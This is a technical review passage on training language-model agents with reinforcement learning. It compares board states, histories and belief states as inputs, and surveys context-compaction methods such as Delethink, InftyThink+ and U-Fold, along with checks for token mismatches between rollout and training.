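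Samineni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may only refine abilities the model already has, and Pass@128 gives a partial test of this. With the current board as input, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Pass@128 on Futoshiki from 11% to 85%. With the action list as input, Pass@128 rose only from 5% to 7% on Futoshiki and fell from 22% to 4% on Sokoban. The apparent limit on what reinforcement learning can add therefore depends at least partly on the input. Even with the current board, though, Qwen2.5-3B's Pass@128 on Sudoku fell from 99% to 94%. A rise in Pass@128 also doesn't prove that the ability was absent before training, because a solution the model would find once in ten thousand attempts would rarely show up in 128.

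### A problem of form

In Sokoban and Futoshiki, as in Sudoku, the moves determine the board, so the model that received only actions had all the information it needed. But it had to reconstruct the board without writing it down, because Yuan and Xie required every model to output its next move without any reasoning. When they let Qwen3-4B reason about a Sudoku, it worked through the grid in its reasoning text, which would have made the inputs harder to compare. Their results therefore show how much worse a model performs when it has to track the board in its activations. The drop may be much smaller for a reasoning model that can write the board down.

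In one control experiment, Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B using only supervised learning, with more examples. It then solved 57.9% of the Futoshiki puzzles from the action list and 62.5% from the current board. So the network could learn to use the action list when it was shown good moves, although it had solved only 0.1% after reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, it solved 2.2% from the action list and 56.2% from the board. Sokoban probably differs because the effect of a move such as "left" depends on where the player and the boxes already are, whereas a Futoshiki move directly names a cell and a number.

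In the other control, they skipped the supervised stage and replaced GRPO's group comparison with the exact advantage of each move, computed by a puzzle-solving algorithm. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, a move scored 0 if the puzzle remained solvable and −1 if it did not. Qwen3-4B now solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles from actions and 64.8% from the current board, which narrowed the gap from 75 points to 10. Much of the original gap probably came from sparse rewards, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail. But on Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B still scored only 28.9% from actions, compared with 83.4% from the board. Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining differences to generalisation, because a model that receives the action list has to learn to treat two histories alike when they lead to the same position, which a model that receives the board does automatically.

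Models that received both boards and actions seem to have relied on the latest board, but not exclusively. When the latest board was removed, Qwen3-4B's success fell to between 0% and 2%. With only the latest board, its success fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. Either the model depended on the history, or the shorter prompt was too different from its training data.

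### Two bounds on the error

The number of possible histories can grow much faster than the number of possible states. If a Sudoku has six blanks and the player enters only correct numbers, in any order, there are 64 possible boards along the way but 1,957 possible lists of moves. With ten blanks, there are 1,024 boards and almost ten million lists.

Yuan and Xie turn this difference into two upper bounds on how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the optimal policy π*. For an episode of H steps, the bounds are

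Histories: shortfall ≤ H·ε_opt + H·C_history·ε_stat

States: shortfall ≤ H·ε_opt + H·C_state·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P

Here ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation, ε_stat is the error in estimating the advantage of each action, and ε_P is the probability that a learned state predictor gets a transition wrong. The factors C measure how well the training policy covers the situations that the optimal policy reaches:

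C = the largest value of √E[(d*/d)²] over all steps and updates

In this formula, d* and d are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the current policy reach a given situation and take a given action there. The expectation is over the current policy. A situation is a complete history in C_history and a state in C_state.

Suppose a task has two actions, the optimal policy always follows one sequence of them, and the current policy acts at random. The random policy produces the right first ten actions with probability 1/1,024. The ratio d*/d is 1,024 for that sequence and 0 for all others, so C_history is √1,024 = 32. At twenty steps, C_history is 1,024. If the task has only ten states and the random policy is equally likely to be in any of them, it reaches the right state and takes the right action with probability 1/20, so C_state is √20, or about 4.5, at both ten and twenty steps.

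The saving depends on many histories leading to the same state. Yuan and Xie illustrate it with the combination lock, which doesn't fit well because only one sequence of actions reaches the tenth position at the tenth step, so under a random policy C_state is as large as C_history. The network that received positions must have learned faster for another reason, probably that it could reuse what it had learned about a position each time it returned there. A large upper bound also doesn't prove that learning from histories fails.

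The extra term 2H³·ε_P arises because the state is predicted rather than observed. The probability that the predictor has made a mistake by any step is at most H·ε_P. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, a wrong state can change the estimated advantage by at most 2H. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over H steps gives H × H·ε_P × 2H. For ten steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the term is 2, out of a maximum return of 10. For thirty steps it is 54, which exceeds the maximum return of 30, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. In the puzzles, the total reward is at most 1, so the same argument gives 2H²·ε_P, which is 0.2 for ten steps.

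Both bounds assume that actions have deterministic effects. The experiments also had the true board available throughout training, and Yuan and Xie trained each puzzle's predictor on 91,000 to 174,000 recorded transitions. An agent has no comparable record of the true state when it works on an unfamiliar server or for a person whose wishes it has to infer.

### Past attempts as evidence

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, also defend using the history, and they contrast language models with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's network received the current board, and its designers had to program its search procedure separately. A language model reads its own earlier output, so it can learn a search procedure as a pattern in text, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back.

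Hu and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn by itself to ignore irrelevant differences between histories. They used GRPO to train a 14,000-parameter transformer on a sliding puzzle with 120 positions, giving it the starting position and the moves so far. They then grouped histories that led the network to nearly the same predictions about its future moves. Late in training, there were 65% to 91% fewer groups than histories. This doesn't show that the network had identified the right state, because before training it chose moves almost at random and also treated nearly all histories alike.

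Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, give a reason for keeping the history that doesn't depend on board positions. A failed attempt may leave the agent where it started, yet still show that a strategy is wrong. Their method is called BARL, for Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning. It treats the problem as one of several possible MDPs, written M, and uses the history hₜ as evidence about which one the model faces. The objective is

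J(π) = E( Σₜ E[ r_M(sₜ, aₜ) ] ), with M drawn from p(M | hₜ)

The inner expectation averages the reward over the problems that are still possible, weighting each by its probability given the history. An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it reveals.

For a maths problem, BARL samples five solutions and treats their final answers, together with the correct one, as hypotheses. It scores each block of 128 tokens under every hypothesis and takes a weighted sum. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model currently assigns that answer a high probability, and less if it fits badly with the rewards so far. Those rewards measure how much each block raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Training therefore favours abandoning a line of reasoning that looked plausible but did not raise this probability.

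BARL was slightly more accurate, on average over four maths benchmarks, than both GRPO and a baseline that used the same progress reward without the hypotheses.

| Starting model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For the two Qwen models, the progress reward accounts for more than half of the gain over GRPO. The savings in length were larger. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than the progress baseline. More frequent reflection does not explain this result, since the original model's responses contained phrases of self-correction more often than the BARL model's but were much less accurate.

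### Whether BARL's target is fair

Zhang and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than the best Markovian one. Their example is a tree with four equally likely answers. A policy that can't use its failed attempts finds the right answer a quarter of the time, while one that receives feedback and remembers it can try the answers in turn until it succeeds. Each level added to the tree halves the first policy's chance of success.

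But a language model trained with GRPO already has its failed attempts in its context. Zhang and colleagues respond in a footnote that a full history also contains the rewards, which a chain of thought lacks. That difference matters in the tree, where the adaptive policy learns at each leaf whether it is right. In a maths test, however, the model isn't told whether a partial solution is correct, and a BARL model has the same text in its context as a GRPO model. The methods differ in how they score that text during training, so the exponential advantage in the proof doesn't apply to the comparison with GRPO.

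Their argument about memorisation is more persuasive. If training repeats the same problems, the prompt determines the answer, and the best policy is to state it at once. Zhang and colleagues limited GRPO to 32 tokens per response and made several passes through the data. The model learned to answer without reasoning, and it matched ordinary GRPO on the training problems but did poorly on new ones. With enough new problems, though, ordinary expected reward should also favour checking and backtracking whenever they raise the chance of success, just as it favours asking about the date format when the episode is long enough.

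Evidence from a toy task has a similar weakness. The agent had to write the prompt's symbol three times in a row within 29 steps, and it trained on the symbols 0 and 1 before a test on 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised 000 and 111 and failed the test, while BARL generalised. But BARL's training signal also rewarded the agent for trying each new triplet from a list of candidates that included 222.

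### Adding the belief to the state

The arguments for a computed state and for history are compatible if the state includes a belief. Suppose a program fails because of bug A with probability 0.6 or bug B with probability 0.4. An agent has two attempts to repair it and undoes any repair that doesn't work. After a failed repair of A, the code is the same as it was at the start.

If the agent receives only the code and always repairs A, it succeeds 60% of the time. The best random strategy, which repairs A with probability 0.6 on each attempt, succeeds 76% of the time. If the agent also receives the updated belief that the bug must be B, it always succeeds. The code alone is therefore not a Markov state. Adding the belief makes it one, so the agent doesn't need the transcript of the failed attempt.

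In Sudoku nothing relevant is hidden, so the model doesn't need a belief, and the history adds no information beyond the board. In BARL's tree, a sufficient state would be the current position and the answers the agent has ruled out. Yuan and Xie include this kind of evidence in the state they suggest for debugging, which consists of the current code and the relevant execution logs. A context cut to a fixed size is also a Markov state only if it keeps the evidence that still matters.

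### Whether networks form beliefs by themselves

If hidden states generate a text, the best prediction of the next token depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the text so far. Tracking these probabilities, or beliefs, therefore helps a model predict text. Researchers test for this tracking with hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions, in that a hidden state changes at random and emits symbols.

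*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines small transformers trained to predict the output of processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can actually occur form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's activations closely reproduced that fractal, although the network had received only the output symbols.

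Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same kind of structure in six open language models that had no special training. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes and fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions from activations to the correct belief. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in beliefs, far more than probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs. The models seem to use this information, because their predictions stayed about as accurate when the researchers set the part of the activations read by the probes to match the correct belief, and became much worse when they set it to match an unrelated one.

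The conditions were favourable, since the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well. The models still typically needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions stopped improving. Even then, Qwen3.5-9B usually predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

Using the information is a separate difficulty when a model has to act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the model already had a full computed state. The researchers estimated its belief b from its activations and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. They then measured

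R = maxₐ Q(b, a) − Q(b, aₜ)

where Q(b, a) is the average value, under the belief b, of the state that action a leads to, and aₜ is the action the model took. R is zero when the model takes the best action by its own apparent beliefs and values.

Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate action and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. The probes decoded the model's belief less accurately when it reasoned, with accuracy falling from 100% to 89.5% for whether the model held the key and from 34.8% to 13.1% for its exact location. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

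The size of the gap is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's immediate actions in new states and 45.2% of its actions after reasoning, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The probes also read only a few tokens next to the decision, so the location may have been available elsewhere in the context. But the wall failures alone show that a correct state in the input doesn't guarantee an action that fits it.

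### Computing the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose removing belief tracking from the language model. They argue that two histories can justify the same belief but look different as text, and a language model may respond to the difference. In their test problem, called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right returns the probabilities to 50–50. A policy based on the belief must then act as it would have before any sound, but a model that reads the transcript might put too much weight on the last sound.

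The Belief-State Engine is a program that applies Bayes' rule after each observation and gives the model only the resulting probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the model then acts as a Markov policy on beliefs, if it never sees the raw history. This guarantees that equal beliefs produce equal action probabilities, but not that the actions are good. The engine also requires someone to list the hidden states and supply the transition and observation probabilities, as the old spoken dialogue systems did.

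In Tiger, an agent should hear more than one sound before opening a door. After one sound, opening the door on the other side earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two matching sounds, the probability of the indicated side is 97%, and opening earns about +6.7. In 40 games, GPT-4o with the engine listened 1.45 times on average and found the safe door 38 times. It found the safe door 32 times when it received only the latest observation, and 32 times when it kept a summary of its beliefs in its own words. In both cases, it opened a door on its first turn in every game.

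The average return was 3.06 with the engine and −12.00 for each alternative, but the 95% confidence interval with the engine runs from −4.41 to 8.24. A separate run of 25 games with the same settings had a success rate of only 84% and an average return of −9.23. With a penalty of 100 points, a few bad games can reverse the result. There is clearer evidence that the model responded to the probabilities it received. When a version of the engine ignored the observations, the belief stayed at 50–50, and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

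A larger test, in which the agent attacked a simulated network with 64 possible hidden states, showed no clear difference in return between the methods. Average returns were −5.40 with the latest observation, −2.80 with the engine and 7.87 with the model's own summary, with widely overlapping intervals. When two histories led to equal beliefs, the agent's actions varied somewhat less with the engine than with the summary, but there were only 24 such pairs.

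Chattopadhayay and Halder's abstract describes six baselines and ten ablations (tests that remove or change one component), but they ran only two of the baselines and three of the ablations. The baselines they left out include ReAct, an agent that receives a growing log of its past thoughts, actions and observations. The experiments therefore don't test their main claim, that a language model does better with a belief than with a history.

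For tasks where nobody can supply the probabilities, *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) stores the state as a knowledge graph, a set of short facts such as "the key is in the drawer". After each observation, the agent adds new facts and removes outdated ones, and before each decision it retrieves the facts relevant to the task. Xu and Fekri report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks of simulated household tasks, shopping and science experiments, using prompting without reinforcement learning. This graph is much easier to build than a table of probabilities, but it doesn't record how likely the key is to be in each unopened drawer.

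### Training a network to describe its state

Another option is to keep the history as the input and train the network to extract the state from it. *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) adds an output to the network that predicts a short description of the agent's situation: its position and direction, the goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action helped and what the agent is carrying. A simulator generates the correct descriptions during training, but the policy never receives them as input. The network's total loss is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus the prediction error.

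This in effect trains the network to predict beliefs. The prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct word. When the history leaves something uncertain, that average is lowest if the network outputs the true probabilities. For example, a network that predicted the preferred date format from the request alone would learn to give day-first a probability of 0.7. The policy shares most of the network with the prediction output, so it can use what the network has learned about the state.

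Nasir and colleagues tested the method on 60 grid tasks with hidden rules and goals. The agent could see only a small area in front of it and received a reward only at the end. It was a small transformer trained with PPO, not a language model. It did better than the same agent without the extra output on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the hard ones. The two did equally well on the easy tasks, and neither could solve the hardest.

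In detailed tests on two medium tasks, the benefit depended on what the description contained. Predicting only the goal and subgoal helped little or not at all, while predicting the position and the effect of the last action worked well. On one of those tasks, the full description had a lower average return than two shorter versions. It was also easier to recover from the network's activations whether the target was visible and which subgoal came next, which suggests that the extra output changed what the network remembered. The method needs a simulator that can read off the true state during training. A coding environment could provide the true state of files and servers, but not what the user meant.

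## Shortening the context and keeping it consistent

A program can compute the current board in a puzzle but usually not the current state of a long coding task, so the model has to work from its transcript, which grows with every file it reads and every test it runs. Eventually the transcript exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take as input. Well before that, processing it takes a lot of computation, because a transformer's attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. A training team therefore has to decide how to cut some of the text.

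Compaction means replacing part of the context with a shorter text so the model can continue its task. Developers can impose a fixed rule, such as keeping only the latest 4,000 tokens. This rule is part of the environment, so the model can adapt to it but not change it. Alternatively, the model can write a summary that replaces the older text. The summary is then one of the model's actions, so reinforcement learning can make summaries that lead to high rewards more likely.

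### What one missing fact costs

Consider again the user who wants the date format fixed and who pasted in a log many pages earlier. Suppose the log contains 03/25/2024 whenever the user wants the month first and 25/03/2024 whenever the user wants the day first. A model with the log in its context can always choose the right format and earn a reward of 1.

Now the context fills up, and the model replaces it with this summary: "The user wants the date format fixed. I have read the log and opened the file." Both kinds of user lead to the same summary, so the model has to treat them alike. Since 70% of users want the day first, the best it can do is 0.7.

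In general, let h be the full history, z the compacted context and R(h, a) the expected return after action a. The best achievable values with and without the history are

With the history: Σₕ P(h | z) maxₐ R(h, a)

With only the compacted context: maxₐ Σₕ P(h | z) R(h, a)

The second can never exceed the first. The difference is 0.3 in the example, but it is zero whenever all the histories that lead to the same summary share a best action. A summary can therefore leave out anything that won't affect a later decision, such as the rest of the log.

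More training on the steps after compaction can't recover a fact that the summary left out. If the summary omits the format in a fifth of episodes, and the average reward is 0.7 in those episodes and 1 in the rest, the overall average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. A team can't tell from that average alone whether the summary omitted the format or the model read it carelessly.

The loss is permanent only if the original is gone. If the log is still on disk and reading it again lowers the reward by 0.02, the model can earn 0.98 by rereading it, compared with 0.9 by asking the user. In *U-Fold*, Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed agents repeatedly calling tools after summarisation to recover facts they had lost. U-Fold keeps the whole conversation and all tool results outside the agent's context. After each user message, it writes a new summary from the full record and selects the tool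 results that matter now, so a detail that once seemed irrelevant can return to the context.

On a simulated retail help desk, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp completed 74.8% of tasks with U-Fold and 70.0% with its full history. Two methods that repeatedly compress the running context completed 55.7% and 24.3%. These agents used prompting, without reinforcement learning. U-Fold's summariser also still has to read a record that keeps growing.

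### Delethink and fixed resets

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, train models to reason under a fixed rule called Delethink. In their main experiment it works as follows:

1. The model receives a maths question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, a program clears the context. The new context contains the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may include a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
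3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. The program repeats the reset until the model finishes or has used five chunks, which allows 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens in total.

A correct answer within this budget earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Let xₗ be the context at the start of chunk l and yₗ,ₜ the t-th token that the model writes in that chunk. Apart from clipping and a division by length, the policy gradient is

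∇J = E( Σₗ Σₜ Â ∇ log π(yₗ,ₜ | xₗ, yₗ,₁, …, yₗ,ₜ₋₁) )

The reset doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient, as a tool's behaviour does. The carried-over tokens appear in two chunks, but the update counts them only in the chunk where the model wrote them. All chunks share the advantage Â of the final answer, so training favours ending a chunk with whatever the next one needs.

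Delethink saves computation in attention. In a single chain of 96,000 tokens, the model compares about 96,000² / 2 = 4.6 billion pairs of tokens. With Delethink, the same amount of reasoning takes 23 chunks, each with 8,000² / 2 = 32 million pairs, for a total of 0.74 billion. Doubling the length raises the total to 18.4 billion pairs for the single chain and 1.5 billion for Delethink. Attention computation therefore grows with the square of the reasoning length in a single chain, but linearly with Delethink.

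The other layers of the network need more computation under Delethink because they process the carried-over tokens twice. For R1-Distill 1.5B, the small reasoning model that Aghajohari and colleagues trained, Delethink needs less computation overall only above about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs 17 times less. The researchers estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 graphics processor with Delethink, compared with 27 months for ordinary training.

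Shortening the context didn't reduce accuracy. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Delethink matched or beat ordinary training on problems from three maths competitions, and a training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. Ordinary training with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower than Delethink, so the later chunks helped. In another run with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model solved 49% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition, using 36,000 tokens on average.

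Maths suits this method because people and models tend to restate intermediate results. Even before training, R1-Distill lost little accuracy with the resets. Crosswords are harder because a word filled in long ago can drop out of the carryover. On 7 × 7 crosswords, two larger models without Delethink training did about as well with resets as without, but on 14 × 14 crosswords they did worse with resets. Training might teach them to copy the grid forward, but Aghajohari and colleagues did not test this.

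Delethink also hides how many tokens are left. The model has 16,000 left at the start of the second chunk and 4,000 at the start of the fifth, but the context doesn't include the chunk number. This may explain why a model trained without the resets performed nearly 4% better when the researchers added them only at test time. They suggest that a short context gives the model the illusion of having room to continue, so it doesn't stop early. Some of Delethink's advantage with very long reasoning may therefore come from not stopping early rather than from using the carryover better. A team that wants the model to pace itself could add the chunk number to the prompt.

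### InftyThink+ and written summaries

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to stop and what to keep. In each round, the model receives the question and its latest summary, reasons further, and writes either a new summary or an answer. Models don't do this reliably without preparation, so Yan and colleagues began with supervised training. They cut existing solutions into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had another model summarise each in at most 1,000 tokens. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, allowing up to five rounds per problem.

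The table shows results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Delethink used. Both the long-chain and summary versions had supervised training before reinforcement learning. The averages cover three maths tests and one science test, and the last two columns give tokens and time per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain, before RL | 26.7 | 41.7 | 12,100 | 111 |
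| One long chain, after RL | 38.8 | 47.3 | 14,500 | 149 |
| Summaries, before RL | 29.5 | 44.1 | 14,200 | 78 |
| Summaries, after RL | 50.9 | 54.0 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Summaries, after RL with efficiency reward | 44.0 | 50.6 | 10,700 | 48 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from more reasoning. At test time, the long chain had to end after 32,000 tokens, while the summary version could use ten rounds of 8,000 tokens each. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, summaries halved the time but raised average accuracy after reinforcement learning only from 57.1% to 58.7%.

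The efficiency reward multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², where n is the number of rounds. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. Yan and colleagues also tried a linear penalty, which is harsher on the second and third rounds. With that penalty, accuracy collapsed late in training because the model stopped reasoning too soon.

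Yan and colleagues also compared their results with Delethink's published ones. InftyThink+ was more accurate throughout training on AIME 2024 and 2025. Both methods used the same starting model and training problems, but InftyThink+ also had the supervised stage, and its training allowed five rounds of about 10,000 tokens, compared with Delethink's total of 24,000. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of writing a summary instead of keeping the latest tokens.

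### How credit reaches an early summary

The model receives no immediate reward for writing a summary. InftyThink+ gives every token in every round the same advantage, based on the final answer, so a summary gets credit when the rounds after it lead to a correct answer.

In the date-format example, suppose that half of the summaries record the format, and that the model assumes day-first when a summary doesn't mention one. In a group of eight rollouts for a month-first user, the four with the format succeed and the others fail. Their GRPO advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to record the format. For a day-first user, all eight succeed, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore teaches the model to record the format only when it is month-first. This works as long as the same model writes and reads the summaries, because it treats a missing note as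 day-first. It would fail if the summaries were written by another model that didn't share the convention.

One of Yan and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern. They replaced the model's summaries with those of a separate language model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%, but afterwards it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The model may have learned conventions that only it could use, or just learned to write better summaries. Its choice of when to summarise also helped a little, since forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 48.4%.

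As with tool calls, sharing credit equally adds noise. Suppose half of the early summaries are good, and the model succeeds 60% of the time after a good one and 20% of the time after a bad one. In a large group, successful rollouts have an advantage of +1.22 and failed ones −0.82. Good summaries receive +0.41 on average and bad ones −0.41, but 40% of the good summaries still receive −0.82, and 20% of the bad ones receive +1.22. An episode with several summaries in a row needs even more rollouts to average out the noise.

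### Memory over long documents

MemAgent, a system from 2025, has the same difficulty with documents that don't fit in the context window. It reads one chunk at a time, rewrites a short memory after each, and answers the question from the final memory alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMTRL*, use the same procedure and describe it as a POMDP:

State: sₜ = (q, D, Mₜ)

Observation: oₜ = (q, Dₜ, Mₜ)

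Action: aₜ = Mₜ₊₁

Here q is the question, D the whole document, Dₜ the current chunk and Mₜ the memory. Strictly, the state should also include the chunk number, because without it the state doesn't determine which chunk the model observes. The model has to select what to keep before it has read the text that shows what is relevant. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, the birthplace may appear in the third chunk and the director's name only in the ninth.

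MemAgent gives every memory update the same credit, based on the final answer. TAMTRL adds a teacher, which is the same model given the current chunk without its irrelevant paragraphs. After the student writes a new memory, the teacher computes the probability of that text given the cleaned chunk. The method averages this probability over the tokens, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the final reward. In a successful rollout, an update therefore gets a larger reward if it resembles what the model would have written without the irrelevant paragraphs. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so the extra computation is modest.

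Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on questions that each came with 100 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The context window was 8,000 tokens, with 5,000 for the chunk and about 1,000 for the memory. Over seven tests, the smaller model scored an average of 37.3% with MemAgent's training and 39.3% with TAMTRL, while the larger model scored 40.2% and 43.2%. Asking another language model to judge each update gave slightly worse results than MemAgent's training.

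Wang and colleagues' algorithm penalises failed attempts, although they interpret their objective as leaving them unpenalised. Every update in a failed rollout has a reward of 0. If another rollout in the group succeeds, this is below the group's mean, so even a perfect update in the failed rollout gets a negative advantage. Training also requires labels that mark the relevant paragraphs. Researchers can easily label documents they assemble themselves, but a coding agent has no such labels for the files it reads.

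### Several hypotheses as vectors

Agents that use tools can carry a written memory too. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) cite MEM1 as an example, a system that learns a written state combining information from successive interactions. They argue that text represents uncertainty poorly because it has to list each possibility separately, and a short summary tends to drop some. For example, an agent looking for a laptop may have ruled out the dresser while the bed, drawer and shelf all remain possible.

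LAMB replaces the text with vectors that go directly into the language model's input. In the default version, four input vectors represent the shared evidence and eight represent separate hypotheses, each with a weight. After an action a with outcome r, hypothesis i gets the score

εᵢ = log p(r | c, δᵢ, a) − the average of this quantity over all hypotheses

where c represents the shared evidence and δᵢ the hypothesis. Suppose there are three hypotheses and the agent finds the drawer empty. The hypothesis that the laptop was in the drawer gave this outcome a probability of 0.1, and the other two gave it 0.9. Their scores are −1.46, +0.73 and +0.73. A network uses the scores to update the vectors and then computes new weights. This resembles Bayes' rule, but the network learns the update from data, and nothing guarantees that the weights are correct probabilities.

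Ding and colleagues trained LAMB to imitate expert actions and predict facts from a simulator, without reinforcement learning. They blocked the imitation signal from reaching the weights directly, so the weights would reflect the evidence and not whatever made the expert's actions easier to copy. LAMB completed 92.5% of simulated household tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5% for PABU, which keeps its belief as text. On simulated science experiments, the figures were 83.5% and 61.5%. About 20% of PABU's actions in the household tasks repeated an action that had recently failed, while LAMB never did this.

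The vectors alone don't explain these results. Success on the household tasks fell to 86.0% without the separate hypotheses and to 80.0% without any memory in the policy's input. When Ding and colleagues used twelve vectors without dividing them between evidence and hypotheses, success fell to 46.5%, far below the version without memory. Gemini 3 Flash also solved 97.5% of the household tasks using its full history, although it was less successful than LAMB on the science experiments.

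Lost facts are harder to find in vectors than in text, because a person can check whether a summary mentions the date format but can't read a vector. Ding and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify an observation from eight steps earlier using the memory. It succeeded 98% of the time with LAMB and 25% of the time, which is chance, with PABU. But they converted PABU's text into a single averaged vector for this test, which may have lost the information.

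### Compaction in deployed coding models

Developers of coding models have begun to include compaction in training. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer to summarise its own context. This lets training use episodes much longer than the context window, including tasks with hundreds of actions, so an early decision to explore the code can get credit for a later success.

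daily.dev's *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a summary of Cursor's post, reports that the trained summaries halved compaction error relative to a carefully written summarisation prompt and used a fifth of the tokens. In one task, an early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns to compile the game Doom for a different type of processor. Several times, it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. A summary of that size can't keep most of what the model has read, so success depends on how much of it the remaining work needs, or on whether the model can look it up again.

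The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate by 7.0 points, to 66.8%, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the rate rose by 3.1 points, to 24.5%. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gained 5.5 and 6.8 points on the same public benchmarks. The developers then used the method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

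### Checking that training uses the same text

After compaction, an episode is no longer one continuous text. Each output has its own context, and the policy gradient needs the probability of that output given exactly that context. Many teams generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, which makes it easy for the two texts to differ. A useful check is the ratio

k = π_train(token | context) / π_infer(token | context)

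where both programs use the same model parameters. If the tokens and contexts match, k should be close to 1, apart from small numerical differences. To keep training stable, Yan and colleagues ignore tokens with k below 0.5 or above 5. This removes noise, but it can also hide a mistake in the text. A team should therefore log how many tokens the filter removes and where they occur.

**Different tokens for the same text.** A model may write "month" as two tokens, "mon" and "th". If the program saves only the text, the tokeniser may later encode it as the single token "month". The update then changes the probability of a token the model never chose. A program that parses a tool call and writes it out again can cause the same problem by changing the spacing. In the logs, the number of tokens in training differs from the number generated, and k jumps at the changed word. Saving the token IDs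 as the model produces them and training on those avoids the problem. The sample code for Delethink does this when it carries the end of one chunk into the next.

A deployed chat system may store conversations as text and encode them again before each reply. Training can match this by re-encoding the conversation from text between turns, provided that it saves the exact input tokens of every call.

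**Missing reasoning.** A chat template is the program that turns a conversation into the model's input. Some templates, including Qwen3's, remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. This can cause two problems. The first occurs when the template removes the reasoning during the rollout, but the trainer joins all the turns into one text that still contains it. The trainer then computes the second turn's probabilities from a context the model never saw. The ratio k is normal in the first turn but drifts from 1 afterwards. Storing each call separately with its own input, as Agent Lightning does, solves this.

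In the second, the reasoning stays in the context during training but disappears when people use the model. Suppose the model works out from the log that the month comes first but doesn't mention this in its visible reply. If the log later drops out of the context too, the model earns 1 in training and only 0.7 in use. The ratio k stays near 1 because both training programs have the same text. The problem appears only in tests with the deployed template, where the model repeats questions or work. The team can keep the reasoning in both settings, or remove it in both so that the model learns to put the facts it will need into its visible replies.

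**Shortened tool output.** Most agents limit the length of a tool's result. If a test program prints hundreds of successful checks before the one that failed, and the agent keeps only the beginning, a failed run can look exactly like a successful one. When this happens, many results in the logs have exactly the maximum length, and tasks with such results fail more often. The model may also run the same command several times, like the agents that Su and colleagues studied. Again, k can't be used to detect the problem. It helps to keep both the beginning and the end of the output, mark the cut clearly, and give the model a way to read the rest.

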